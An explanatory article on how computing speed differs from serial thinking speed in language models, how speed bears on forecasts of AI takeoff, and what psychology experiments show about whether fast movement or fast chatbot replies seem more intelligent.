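# Computing speed, the appearance of intelligence, and the pace of AI takeoff

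## What does it mean for one mind to be faster than another?

Computers do many things faster than people, and artificial intelligence (AI) has extended the list from arithmetic to writing, programming and research. This difference in speed raises two questions. The first is whether a machine that moves, answers or computes quickly seems more intelligent to people than a slow one, and whether the speed makes it any better at what it does. The second is whether progress in AI speeds up, and by how much, if AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and work faster than human researchers.

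People who argue about either question can easily misunderstand each other, because "fast" means different things for a chip, a reply, a train of thought and a whole data centre. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show these differences well because engineers measure all of these speeds in them.

### Clock speed, latency, serial speed and throughput

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short strings of characters. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at about three-quarters of an English word. To produce a token, the computer does a forward pass, running data once through all the layers of the model's neural network. Each pass takes account of the text so far, including the tokens already written, so writing K tokens takes K passes in a row (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022, *Fast Inference from Transformers via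 Speculative Decoding*).

Suppose a model writes a 10,000-token report, about 7,500 words, at 50 tokens a second. It finishes in 200 seconds. If the operator runs a hundred copies of the model, each writing its own report, a hundred reports are ready after 200 seconds, but a customer who wants only one still waits 200 seconds. Running the copies raises throughput, the total work a system completes per unit of time, a hundredfold, but leaves the model's serial speed at 50 tokens a second. Serial speed is how quickly one mind or program completes a chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before.

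A single copy with a hundred times the serial speed would produce as many reports per hour as the hundred copies, but it would finish much sooner when each report builds on the last, as in a hundred rounds of rewriting.

| | One report | Reports per hour | A hundred reports, each building on the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, 50 tokens a second | 200 seconds | 18 | about 5½ hours |
| A hundred copies, 50 tokens a second each | 200 seconds | 1,800 | about 5½ hours |
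| One copy, 5,000 tokens a second | 2 seconds | 1,800 | 200 seconds |

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt applied the same rule to a single forward pass in *How fast can we perform a forward pass*. If a machine runs a thousand passes side by side and each takes one second, the time for a pass is one second, even though the machine completes an average of one pass per millisecond.

Latency is the time between a request or event and the system's response to it. CNCF's *Why goodput matters more than throughput for LLM serving* (2026) defines two parts of it that engineers often track for chatbots: the wait before anything appears on the screen, and the time each further token takes. Only the second directly reflects serial speed, and a model with high serial speed can still keep its user waiting. Reasoning models first write out working that is not part of the answer the user sees. At 50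 tokens a second, 5,000 tokens of hidden working leave the user looking at an empty screen for 100 seconds. A system can also have low latency without thinking, as a mousetrap does.

Clock speed is the least informative measure of how fast an AI thinks, because no useful piece of a model's work fits into one tick of the clock. The clock is the regular signal that paces a chip's operations, and it ticks about a billion times a second in the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most large AI models. Synapses in the brain typically fire between one and a hundred times a second, and people sometimes divide the first number by the second and conclude that AI thinks millions of times faster than humans. Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) explains the mistake. A forward pass through a large model, which produces one token, chains together some 200 multiplications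 of large grids of numbers. Each multiplication must take about 100 microseconds if the chip is to work efficiently, which is on the order of a hundred thousand ticks. The whole pass therefore takes about 20 milliseconds, so the model can complete about 50 passes a second. Erdil's estimates were for the hardware of the time, and faster systems exist, but producing a token still takes vastly longer than a tick.

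### Why copies are easier to add than speed

An operator can buy throughput much more easily than serial speed. To generate a token, a GPU has to read the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the network, from its memory. One reading can serve many users' requests at once, a technique called batching. TDWI's *Latency vs throughput in AI* (2026) gives the example of hardware that handles ten requests a second one by one but might handle fifty or more in batches.

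Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out the trade-off in detail. In the simplest case, with one GPU and short texts, the time per token is the time to read the parameters or the time to do the arithmetic for every request in the batch, whichever is longer. While the batch is small, reading takes longer, so adding requests lowers the cost per token without slowing anyone down. Past a certain batch size, the arithmetic takes longer, and each added request slows down every user's tokens.

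To raise serial speed, the operator can spread the model over several GPUs, so that each has less to read. But the GPUs must then exchange results several times in every layer of the network, and these exchanges take longer as the number of GPUs grows. In Erdil's equations, each model therefore has a number of GPUs that maximizes its serial speed, and adding more makes each token slower. The operator can still run more copies of the model, because another set of GPUs can always serve another set of requests.

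Speculative decoding lets a large model generate text in fewer sequential passes. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in a single forward pass, keeping it up to the first token that fails the check. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a passage of nine tokens, which would normally take the large model nine passes; a draft of five lets it check five positions in one pass. The method works because a model can check many positions at once even though it cannot write them at once, and because a smaller model can handle the easier stretches well enough. Leviathan and colleagues obtained identical output two to three times faster. Where the small model guesses badly, the large model goes back to working token by token.

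### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related distinction about minds in general in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on machines that far exceed human ability. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as that brain does. In a passage reprinted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), he says that an emulation running ten thousand times faster than the original brain would write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic is correct, since four hours at that speed equal about four and a half years at the original speed.

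A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many general domains (*Collective superintelligence*). Its designers can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter qualitatively, so it can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. Bostrom compares this difference to the one between humans and other animals.

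One mind can think faster than another without thinking better, so some writers treat speed as a separate subject. *LLMs can be faster*, a note on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, points out that future systems might be little more intelligent than people but far faster, since no law of nature requires human-level thinking to happen at human speed.

Katja Grace (2014) compares a fast mind with a crowd in *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. In Grace's example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one, depending on how much their searches varied and whether they found a clever way to complement one another. Grace argues that the group gains less because it can only help with a task that divides into parts, its members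 must spend effort communicating, and it cannot produce any single piece of work as quickly as a comparable fast mind. Grace infers from this that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can do, at least as well.

Grace saw a weakness in this inference. Groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches, and they can get further than one person thinking for longer. Grace replied that a single fast system could try varied approaches one after another. Perhaps it could, but only if it were capable of real variety. Copies of a current AI model face a similar difficulty because they largely share the same biases, and quantum mechanics might have advanced sooner with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins, as the economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.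 Neither running a mind faster nor running more copies of it adds diversity.

A collective can also react quickly without doing any new thinking at the time. If somebody steals chewing gum from the American chain store Target, an employee can react as quickly as any other individual, but the company as a whole does no extra thinking at that moment. As Grace observes, the company did its thinking about theft earlier, when it set up procedures and incentives, which may have taken months or years.

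Writers do not always distinguish one fast mind from many copies. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind list "internal processing speed" among the advantages of digital minds, and they use the term to cover both faster sequential computation (depth) and more parallel computation (breadth). The two are interchangeable for some purposes, but not for the hundred rounds of rewriting.

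### Takeoff, and why speed enters it

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters call a takeoff fast or slow according to its length, and some say "hard" and "soft" instead. For Bostrom, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days and a slow one lasts decades to centuries. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes a soft takeoff as lasting years or decades.

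The start and end of the period can also be chosen differently. In a report, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, starts the period before AI reaches human level, when it can automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. The period ends when AI can automate all of them. For the end point, Genewein and colleagues set a high bar for superintelligence. It should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less, so their end point already includes speed.

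A fast takeoff is one that takes little calendar time, while a fast mind does a lot of thinking in an hour. Neither implies the other. Very fast AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments, and many slow ones might still advance the field very quickly.

A feedback loop links the two. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, begins with AI that does perhaps 1% of the work of making the next AI, by helping programmers finish a little sooner. Later systems might do 5% of the work, then 50%, and a system that could do anything humans do could take over the rest. It would work faster than people, and its owners could start millions of copies for much less than it costs to train millions of employees. Better AI would then produce better AI at a rising rate. Steinhardt's stated reason for timing forward passes was that their speed will affect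 how quickly research and development goes if future AI systems do that work.

Forecasts of takeoff usually assume both kinds of advantage. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines a superhuman AI researcher as a system that matches the best human in the field, works faster, and is cheap enough to run in many copies. *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explores Steinhardt's forecast of a hypothetical language model in 2030, with 1.8 million copies that each think at five times human speed. In 2.4 months, each copy would complete a year of human work, for a total of 1.8 million years. The post estimates that matching this output in the same 2.4 months would take about 40 million people, which is more than the number of software engineers in the world.

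However, the total consists of 1.8 million separate years, and no copy has followed a line of thought for longer than one year. If a problem takes a human ten years and each step depends on the one before, a single copy needs two years to solve it, and 1.8 million copies working together need just as long. A commenter on the post suggested that learning might face a similar limit. The post's author agreed that this was a good point and asked for examples, having heard only that some mathematical problems might be like that.

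In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine AIs spending the equivalent of a million years on an area of mathematics that is only five years old. This example needs similar care, because they attribute it to AIs running both faster than brains and in parallel. A single mind would have to think 200,000 times faster than a human to do a million years of thinking in five. Copies that pooled what they learned could do it at far lower speeds, if the learning can be divided among them.

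Whether AI research can be divided this way matters a good deal for takeoff. Experiments have what Trammell calls serial depth, meaning that some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each run. Trammell thinks that how much of the field's work can be done in parallel is an important empirical question, and that researchers have barely begun to study it.

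## Does moving fast make a simple thing seem to have a mind?

An observer can see what a system does and how quickly it does it, but not how fast it thinks. People readily see life, and even motives, in moving things that have no thoughts. Such things often look more alive when they move faster. It is less clear whether speed also makes them look more intelligent, and the best-known experiments suggest that a human pace makes them look more intelligent than a fast one does.

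### How little behaviour it takes

The classic experiment is Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's *A Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They showed people a film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a part that opened and closed like a door. When asked to describe what happened, all but one viewer wrote about living beings, usually people. For example, one viewer described a man waiting for a girl, who arrives with another man, and the conflict that follows. Heider and Simmel asked other viewers what kind of person each shape was. That question already treats the shapes as people, but the answers were surprisingly similar. According to UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, a page for a psychology class, 97% called the large triangle aggressive or a bully, and 75% found the disc timid or frightened.

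In 2000 the psychologists Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman reduced the display to a single dot and had viewers rate how alive it looked, as if it were a particle under a microscope. The dot changed speed and direction once, and the larger the change, the more alive it looked. *Motion context and animacy* later found the same result, and also found that it depends on the dot's surroundings. When the dot reached a motionless rectangle just as it changed speed and direction, viewers tended not to see the change as intentional, since a collision could explain it.

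In *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg designed very simple machines and asked what an observer would make of them. One is a small cart with a light sensor at each front corner and a motor for each back wheel. A wire runs from each sensor to the motor on the same side, and the more light the sensor receives, the faster that motor turns.

Suppose a lamp stands ahead of the cart and a little to its left. The left sensor is nearer to the lamp and receives more light, so the left motor turns its wheel faster than the right one does, and the cart swerves right, away from the lamp. As it moves away, both sensors receive less light and both motors slow down, until the cart creeps along or stops in the dark, as if it were afraid of the light.

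Crossing the wires makes the left sensor drive the right motor and the right sensor drive the left. With the lamp in the same place, the right wheel now turns faster and the cart swerves left, towards the lamp. As the cart approaches, the light gets brighter, both motors speed up, and the cart hits the lamp at full speed. This cart looks aggressive, though it has the same parts as the one that looked timid.

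Braitenberg did not measure anyone's reactions, but Heider and Simmel's results make it likely that many people would describe the cart as afraid or aggressive. Speed matters in his example because it changes with the cart's distance from the lamp. Observers would have little reason to describe the cart that way if it moved at a constant high speed regardless of where the lamp was.

Even so, a constant speed can affect whether something looks alive. Szego (2009), in *An Investigation into the Motion Cues Eliciting a Perception of Animacy*, found that people judged a faster dot to be alive more often than an identical slower one. The same was true when both dots moved at the same speed but an optical illusion made one seem faster. But seeming faster didn't always make something seem more alive. People thought falling objects moved faster than rising ones, but more of them judged the rising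 objects to be alive, perhaps because gravity explains a fall. And when people sorted dots moving at various speeds into living and not living, about as many judged the slower dots to be alive as judged the faster ones to be alive.

### Timescale bias

In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007) ran four studies on how speed affects the impression of a mind. They expected people to see more mind in things that move at about human speed than in faster or slower ones, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested in 1996. They called this tendency timescale bias.

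They first asked 240 students and passers-by to rate familiar things. Each person rated ten or eleven items from a list of 22 that included wolves, sloths, hummingbirds, Venus flytraps and rocks, marking one line to show how fast the item moves and another to show how much it appears to have a mind. The further an item's speed was from human speed, the less mind people saw in it, with average correlations between −0.44 and −0.63 in the three groups of participants. Rocks and plants could account for much of this, since they barely move and hardly anyone thinks they have minds. Among the animals alone, however, the ratings still fitted a curve that peaked at middle speeds, but not a straight line. The animals' brain weight did not predict the ratings.

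People know more about a wolf than how fast it runs, so Morewedge and colleagues varied speed directly in their second study. In it, 63 students watched nine films of robots, animated shapes and action figures such as a plastic Godzilla. The medium versions matched the rhythm of human walking. The slow versions ran at less than half the medium speed, some at only 7% of it, and the fast versions ran at 2.5 to 8 times the medium speed. Students saw three films at each speed and rated how conscious, intentional, thoughtful and intelligent each figure seemed.

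Figures moving at human speed got the highest ratings and the fastest ones got the lowest. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that very fast robots may have looked automated, and so incapable of thought. Another possible explanation is that viewers had little time to make anything of the fast figures, because the fast films lasted three seconds on average and the medium ones 26 seconds. However, the slow films lasted 88 seconds, and their figures still got lower ratings than those in the medium ones.

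In the third study, 49 students watched three people walk down a city street, one slowly, one at a normal pace and one fast. The first walker moved at 0.67, 1.35 or 2.03 metres per second, depending on the student. Students rated how competent, intelligent and smart each walker seemed, and how much each seemed to have a mind. The normal-paced walker again received the highest ratings, but this time the slowest received the lowest. Ratings of the first walker each student saw also peaked at the normal pace, so the peak did not depend on comparing one walker with another.

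The fourth study separates the effect of relative speed from that of absolute speed. In a 35-second film, a purple blob oozes down a street, eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle, while animated people walk a dog, jog and smoke in the background. Each of 94 students saw one of three versions, which differed only in whether the people moved at the blob's pace, a third of that pace, or 3.3 times that pace. Students saw the most mind in the blob when the people moved at its pace. Since the blob's own speed never changed, the difference must come from its speed relative to theirs. Film length and the ease of following what the blob was doing cannot explain the result either, since they also stayed the same.

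Morewedge and colleagues explain the bias by when it is useful to infer another creature's intentions. If something moves far faster than you do, you can neither catch it nor avoid it, so working out what it wants is little use, and a fixed rule such as "run away" or "play dead" works better. If something is very slow, you can easily outmanoeuvre it whatever it wants. Inferring intentions is more useful with creatures of about your own speed, whose actions you can also learn by imitation. The researchers add that people tend to see more mind in whatever resembles themselves. The explanation is plausible, but the four studies show only that the bias exists, and people would give much the same ratings if they simply favoured whatever looks normal.

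### Is it mind that people see, or normality?

The four studies agree, but the evidence is thin. Three of them used between 49 and 94 students each. The argument about relative speed depends on the blob study, which found a small effect. The peak accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings, and the result was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

One of the original researchers later helped to challenge the interpretation. If people really see more mind in someone who walks at a normal pace, they should credit that person with more of every mental capacity, including the capacity to scheme. If they simply like normal walkers better, they should see more good traits in them and fewer bad ones. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, showed the original films of walkers to 96 students and found the second pattern. Normal walkers scored highest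 on good traits overall and lowest on bad ones. The individual traits, which students rated from 1 to 7, are less uniform:

| | Slow walker | Normal walker | Fast walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart | 4.30 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Clever | 4.60 | 4.54 | 4.53 |
| Helpful | 3.84 | 4.76 | 3.76 |
| Patient | 5.07 | 4.69 | 3.02 |
| Scheming | 4.11 | 3.92 | 4.47 |
| Irritable | 4.18 | 3.75 | 4.81 |

Compared with normal walkers, fast walkers' ratings dropped most for patience and helpfulness, perhaps because they seemed to be in a hurry. They seemed exactly as smart as normal walkers and almost exactly as clever, so there is little reason here to think that moving fast makes people look less intelligent. General liking accounted for 63% of the link between unusual speed and bad traits, but only 22% of the link with good ones. Hernandez and colleagues tested only human walkers, so their result doesn't explain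 why sped-up robots seemed mindless.

The original slow and fast walkers may also have looked odd. In a student thesis, *Attributing Mind to Others*, Zhuzha (2011) points out that they moved at speeds rarely seen on a real street, among pedestrians who walked normally. Zhuzha filmed walkers on an empty street at 3.92, 4.66 and 5.72 kilometres per hour, all within the normal range, and the bias disappeared. Average ratings of mind were 5.08, 5.08 and 5.14 out of 7. The study found no sign of an effect, but with 64 participants, or about 21 per speed, it could easily have missed a small one. Zhuzha also measured the participants' own walking speeds and found that they saw no more mind in walkers who matched their pace. This is evidence against the idea that people judge walkers by comparison with themselves.

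A later experiment supports the fast side of the curve for simple figures. In *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution*, Morales-Bader, Castillo and colleagues (2020) asked people to describe films of two stick figures, and scored each description from 0 to 5 by how much intention it contained. Descriptions of the sped-up films averaged 1.98, against 2.47 for the originals. The comparison group came from an earlier experiment in the same paper. The result cannot show a peak because there was no slow version.

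The pattern of movement mattered far more than its speed. Descriptions averaged about 1 out of 5 when the figures drifted at random and 3.4 when one figure seemed to trick or coax the other. Speeding up the random films cut their score from 1.48 to 0.54, but speeding up the films of tricking and coaxing lowered theirs only from 3.52 to 3.25, a difference that could be due to chance. Speed seems to matter most when the movement itself gives the viewer little information.

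Slow-motion film of real people fits the theory less well. If timescale bias applied, a foul or an assault should look less deliberate in slow motion. Caruso and colleagues found that slow motion made a violent act look more intentional, according to *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (2018), perhaps because the offender seems to have had longer to think. The referees in the 2018 study also chose harsher punishments for high-impact tackles seen in slow motion. However, elite football officials saw no more intent in slow motion than at normal speed in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* (2020). None of these results shows that slow movement makes people look mindless.

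### Robots that hurry, slow down and pause

In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018) showed 40 people a robot arm carrying a cup along a fixed path, slowly or quickly, with or without a pause. The faster arm seemed more confident, and its cup seemed lighter, but people rated it barely more competent. Pausing made the arm seem less confident and less competent, and had a much stronger effect than speed. Because the experiment compared only two speeds, it could not have detected whether ratings peaked at a speed between them.

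Speed and confidence also went together in *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026). A robot that slowed down while avoiding a person seemed more hesitant, fragile and weak than one that sped up. But as Zhou and colleagues' results show, people can think a machine is confident without thinking it is intelligent.

A pause before a movement may make a robot seem more intelligent. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe, 2025), a robot arm moved a piece in a board game. It seemed more intelligent when it stopped for 2 seconds before lifting the piece than when it stopped for 0.2 seconds, and more alive when it withdrew quickly afterwards. A stop before a move can look like thought rather than trouble, unlike a stop halfway through carrying a cup. But only ten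 people took part, and neither effect reached significance when they watched the arm on video. The study also tested six changes of timing on seven scales, and two of the 42 comparisons passed the usual threshold for significance, about as many as would be expected by chance.

The right speed may also depend on what the robot is doing. In *The Effect of Robot Posture and Idle Motion on Spontaneous Emotional Contagion*, Casso, Li and colleagues (2022) had a small robot tell sad stories to 15 students while its head moved up and down once every 4, 12 or 16 seconds. The students found it more intelligent and more human when its head moved slowly. Casso and colleagues think the slow movement suited the sad stories, but they have not yet tested whether a robot telling cheerful stories would do better to move faster.

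## Does a faster answer make an AI seem more intelligent?

A chatbot has no body to watch, so the timing of its answers is one of the few things people can observe about how it works. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing imagined an interrogator who exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and must decide whether it is a person. The interrogator asks it to add 34,957 and 70,764, and the machine pauses for about thirty seconds before giving an answer that is wrong by 100. A computer could give the correct sum at once, but most people could not, so the pause and the mistake both help the machine pass for human.

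Most people who use a chatbot know that it is a machine, but its response time could still affect their opinion of it. They may take speed as a sign of competence. The designers of compar:IA, a French government website where the public compares chatbots, expected faster answers to seem more fluent and reliable, according to *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026). Or people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people rated a painting higher if they believed the artist had spent 18 hours on it rather than 4.

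People may also give credit for work they can see. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, used that name for their finding that people can prefer a website that makes them wait, if it shows them what it is doing, to one that gives the same results instantly. Finally, waiting may simply be a cost. Traditional guidelines for software hold that a delay of about one second preserves a user's train of thought and that attention drifts after about ten, as Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, explain. These accounts make different predictions:

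| | If an answer takes longer | If the whole answer appears at once |
|---|---|---|
| Speed signals competence | It seems worse | It seems at least as good |
| Delay signals thought | It seems better | It seems worse |
| Visible work earns credit | No difference, if people could already see the work | It seems worse |
| Waiting is only a cost | People like or use the service less | People like it at least as much |

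### A pause before the first word

Tan and colleagues tested the effect of a pause on 240 American adults who regularly used AI assistants. Each person did three writing tasks with help from GPT-4o. Some had creative tasks, such as inventing a slogan, and others had advice tasks, such as improving an email to a friend who was thinking of becoming an artist. Each person had a fixed delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of each reply, during which the screen showed only a pulsing cursor. The rest of the reply followed at 25 tokens a second for everyone.

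People then rated the replies from 1 to 7 on seven qualities. Thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 after a 2-second wait, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. Usefulness averaged higher at 9 seconds (6.44) than at 2 seconds (6.19). The delay made no detectable difference to clarity, relevance, understanding of the task, trust, or whether the replies met expectations. People sent about the same number of requests at each delay.

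These effects are small. The largest is about a third of a point, and the delay accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in thoughtfulness and 3% in usefulness. Testing seven qualities also makes it more likely that at least one difference arose by chance. After the usual correction for multiple tests, the result for thoughtfulness would barely remain statistically significant, and the result for usefulness would not. The researchers also excluded 63 people whose replies typically arrived more than 20% later than planned. That margin is only 0.4 seconds for the fastest group but 4 seconds for the slowest, so most of those excluded were probably in the fastest group, which may have made it less comparable with the others.

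The participants' explanations give some support to the idea that people take a delay as a sign of thought. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% described it as the AI thinking or processing, although about 45% said it made little or no difference to them. Long waits also made some people suspect a fault. One person who waited 20 seconds for each reply wondered whether their internet connection had failed.

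None of the seven questions was about how intelligent the assistant seemed. The closest was whether its responses were "thoughtful and took the nuances of the task into account", which is a judgement about the text. A report that slower chatbots seem more intelligent therefore goes beyond what Tan and colleagues measured. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* warns that people who equate slowness with quality may trust slow systems too much. That could happen, but in this experiment trust did not rise with the delay.

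### The same words, streamed or all at once

Much larger effects appeared on compar:IA. A visitor to the site types a question, and two anonymous chatbots answer it side by side. The visitor can vote for one answer or declare a tie, and only then learns which models wrote the answers. Researchers and companies use votes like these to rank AI models, assuming that people are voting on the text.

In March 2026 the site began storing answers to save money. When a visitor asked a question that the same model had recently answered, the software chose at random whether to request a new answer or reuse a stored one. New answers streamed, appearing bit by bit as the model wrote them. The programmers wanted stored answers to look the same, so their code released each one in about fifteen pieces with short pauses between them, but a bug cut the pauses short. The median time for an answer to appear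 in full was 0.3 seconds for stored answers and 4.3 seconds for new answers to the same questions.

The flaw created a useful experiment. Since the software chose at random, visitors who saw a stored answer should have been much like those who saw a new answer to the same question from the same model. Chen and colleagues found almost no differences in who the visitors were or when they visited. The stored answers were about 1% longer, which should have helped them slightly because voters tend to prefer longer answers.

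Visitors strongly preferred the streamed answers. Excluding ties, stored answers, which appeared all at once, won only 22% of 474 votes against new ones. When the researchers compared answers to the same question and controlled for which models were competing, appearing all at once lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points.

Two answers from one model to the same question can still differ in wording, so Chen and colleagues looked at 265 texts that had received decisive votes both when streamed and when shown all at once. The same text won 57% of its votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters could also tick labels to describe an answer. When the text appeared at once, they were 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. Voters may have ticked these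 labels to justify a choice they had already made, so the labels do not prove that anyone doubted a particular fact. But if speed made an answer seem competent, one would expect the opposite pattern.

The penalty for stored answers was larger when they were finished while the other answer was still appearing. But stored answers also received fewer thumbs-up when both answers on the screen were stored, so this contrast cannot be the whole explanation. A pause before the first word cannot be the whole explanation either, because the site shows the two answers together once both models have begun.

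The experiment covers only questions that several visitors asked in the same words. Many were short, such as a request for the capital of France, and others were longer exercises. The penalty for appearing at once was 48 points among answers of more than 1,500 characters and 19 points among those under 300. However, the figure for short answers is very uncertain, and a separate test found no clear trend with length. Most visitors left without voting. Across all conversations, appearing at once raised an answer's chance of losing a vote from about 11% by only 2.3 points.

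### Why it helps to watch an answer appear

One possible explanation is the labour illusion, in which people value a service more when they can see it working. Buell and Norton asked 266 people to search for flights on an imitation travel website, where most of them waited between 10 and 60 seconds. Some saw a changing list of the sites it was searching and the fares it was finding, while others saw only a progress bar. Everyone got the same flights. On average, people who could see the search rated the service's value at 5.36 out of 7, compared with 4.96 for those who could not.

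In another experiment, 118 people tried two travel sites, one that gave instant results and one that made them wait, and said which they would choose. When the slower site showed its search, 62% chose it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% chose it after 30 seconds and 23% after 60 seconds.

A streaming answer also shows work in progress, but the reader watches the answer itself instead of an animation. Text that appears all at once may look as though less work went into it. Chen and colleagues point out another possible explanation, unrelated to effort. Text that appears gradually may be easier to follow, while a full block may look like a stock reply or encourage people to skim.

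In an experiment with AI writing tools cited by Chen and colleagues, people gave the highest ratings to text that appeared slightly faster than average reading speed. This could reflect timescale bias, or the simpler possibility that people like text they can keep up with. To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues suggest telling half the readers that software sets the pace and that it has nothing to do with how hard the model worked. This should weaken the preference for streaming if people are rewarding effort, but not if they prefer streaming because it makes text easier to read.

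### Slower writing earns no extra credit

If people like watching an answer appear, they might like it more when it takes longer. Simply comparing fast and slow answers cannot test this, because difficult questions tend to get long answers, which take longer to write. Chen and colleagues therefore examined 324,029 conversations on compar:IA in which both answers were new, and calculated how much longer each answer took than normal for that model and answer length.

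Some kinds of text might still be slower to produce than others, so the researchers also used delays caused by congestion. When a company's computers are busy, its models' answers arrive late whatever people have asked. The researchers predicted each visitor's wait from how slow the same model had been for other visitors that day. The visitor's own question could not have caused those delays, so a link between the predicted wait and the visitor's vote should come from the wait itself.

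Slower answers did not win detectably more or less often. The plausible effects of doubling the response time ranged from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4 points, so a large benefit is unlikely but a moderate loss is still possible. One weakness of the method is that congestion may have changed some answers as well as delaying them, since reasoning models wrote out less of their working on busy days.

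This agrees with the travel experiment, in which people rated longer waits lower even when they could see the search. It is also compatible with the result on thoughtfulness, because Tan and colleagues delayed only the first word, whereas congestion increased the total time to the last word. People may take a pause before an answer as a sign of thought without seeing slow text output the same way.

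Longer waits made visitors less likely to ask a second question. About 23% of visitors asked one, and each doubling of the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 points less likely to continue than in the fastest tenth. Votes don't measure this effect, because a delay that slows both answers gives neither an advantage.

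Visitors to compar:IA know they are testing chatbots, so Chen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ordinary use. They analysed about 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share. To separate the effect of delay from that of content, they compared each reply with others of similar length from the same model, and again used other people's delays to measure congestion. They also compared only models in use during the same hour, since users may behave differently at busy times of day.

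Here too, slower replies made people less likely to send another message. When congestion made a reply take roughly 2.7 times as long, the chance of another message fell by 1.8 percentage points, from an average of 39%. The effect was clear for the older GPT-3.5 models, but the congestion estimate for GPT-4-class models was too uncertain to show whether there was any effect. Stopping is also hard to interpret, because some people stop when they have what they need.

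These findings matter for Tan and colleagues' proposal that developers of writing and research tools might deliberately slow some replies. A short pause might make a reply seem a little more thoughtful, but it would not improve it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this comes close to deception, and recommend telling users about the delays or letting them control the pace. Chen and colleagues advise against adding delay to make answers seem more thoughtful, since longer waits in their data brought fewer follow-up questions and no extra votes.

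### When speed helps and when it hurts

Speed is most likely to help when people think that a task should be easy for a machine. Efendić and colleagues asked people to imagine, for example, that they worked in sales and had received a forecast from a colleague or an algorithm. Nobody actually had to wait. A short description told them whether the forecast had come immediately or after a long pause, and they rated its accuracy. In a study of 486 people, the average ratings out of 7 were:

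| | Fast forecast | Slow forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Human colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Responding slowly greatly improved people's view of the human forecaster and slightly worsened their view of the algorithm. People assumed in both cases that a slow forecast had taken more effort. But about 81% thought that predicting sales was difficult for a person, and about 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. Extra effort therefore made the person seem careful, but it didn't improve people's view of an algorithm doing a task that should have been easy for it.

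Efendić and colleagues then varied the difficulty in two studies of 100 people each. They described a forecast as easy if it was based on nine or ten pieces of information and very difficult if it was based on one or two. Slow forecasts seemed more accurate than fast ones when the task was difficult. When the task was easy, slow forecasts seemed less accurate in one study and no different in the other. These results combine human and algorithmic forecasts, and the studies were too small to show much about algorithms alone.

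People became less tolerant of a slow algorithm as they gained experience with it. In another study, 236 people rated an algorithm's forecasts for 12 football matches. The algorithm was described as either always fast or always slow. People rated the fast algorithm's forecasts 0.44 points higher than the slow one's on the first match and 0.78 points higher on the last.

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*. They were interested in algorithms that help people make important decisions, such as whether to consider a prisoner for parole. People may regard such decisions as difficult even for a machine, which would reconcile the two findings, but the studies also differed in other ways.

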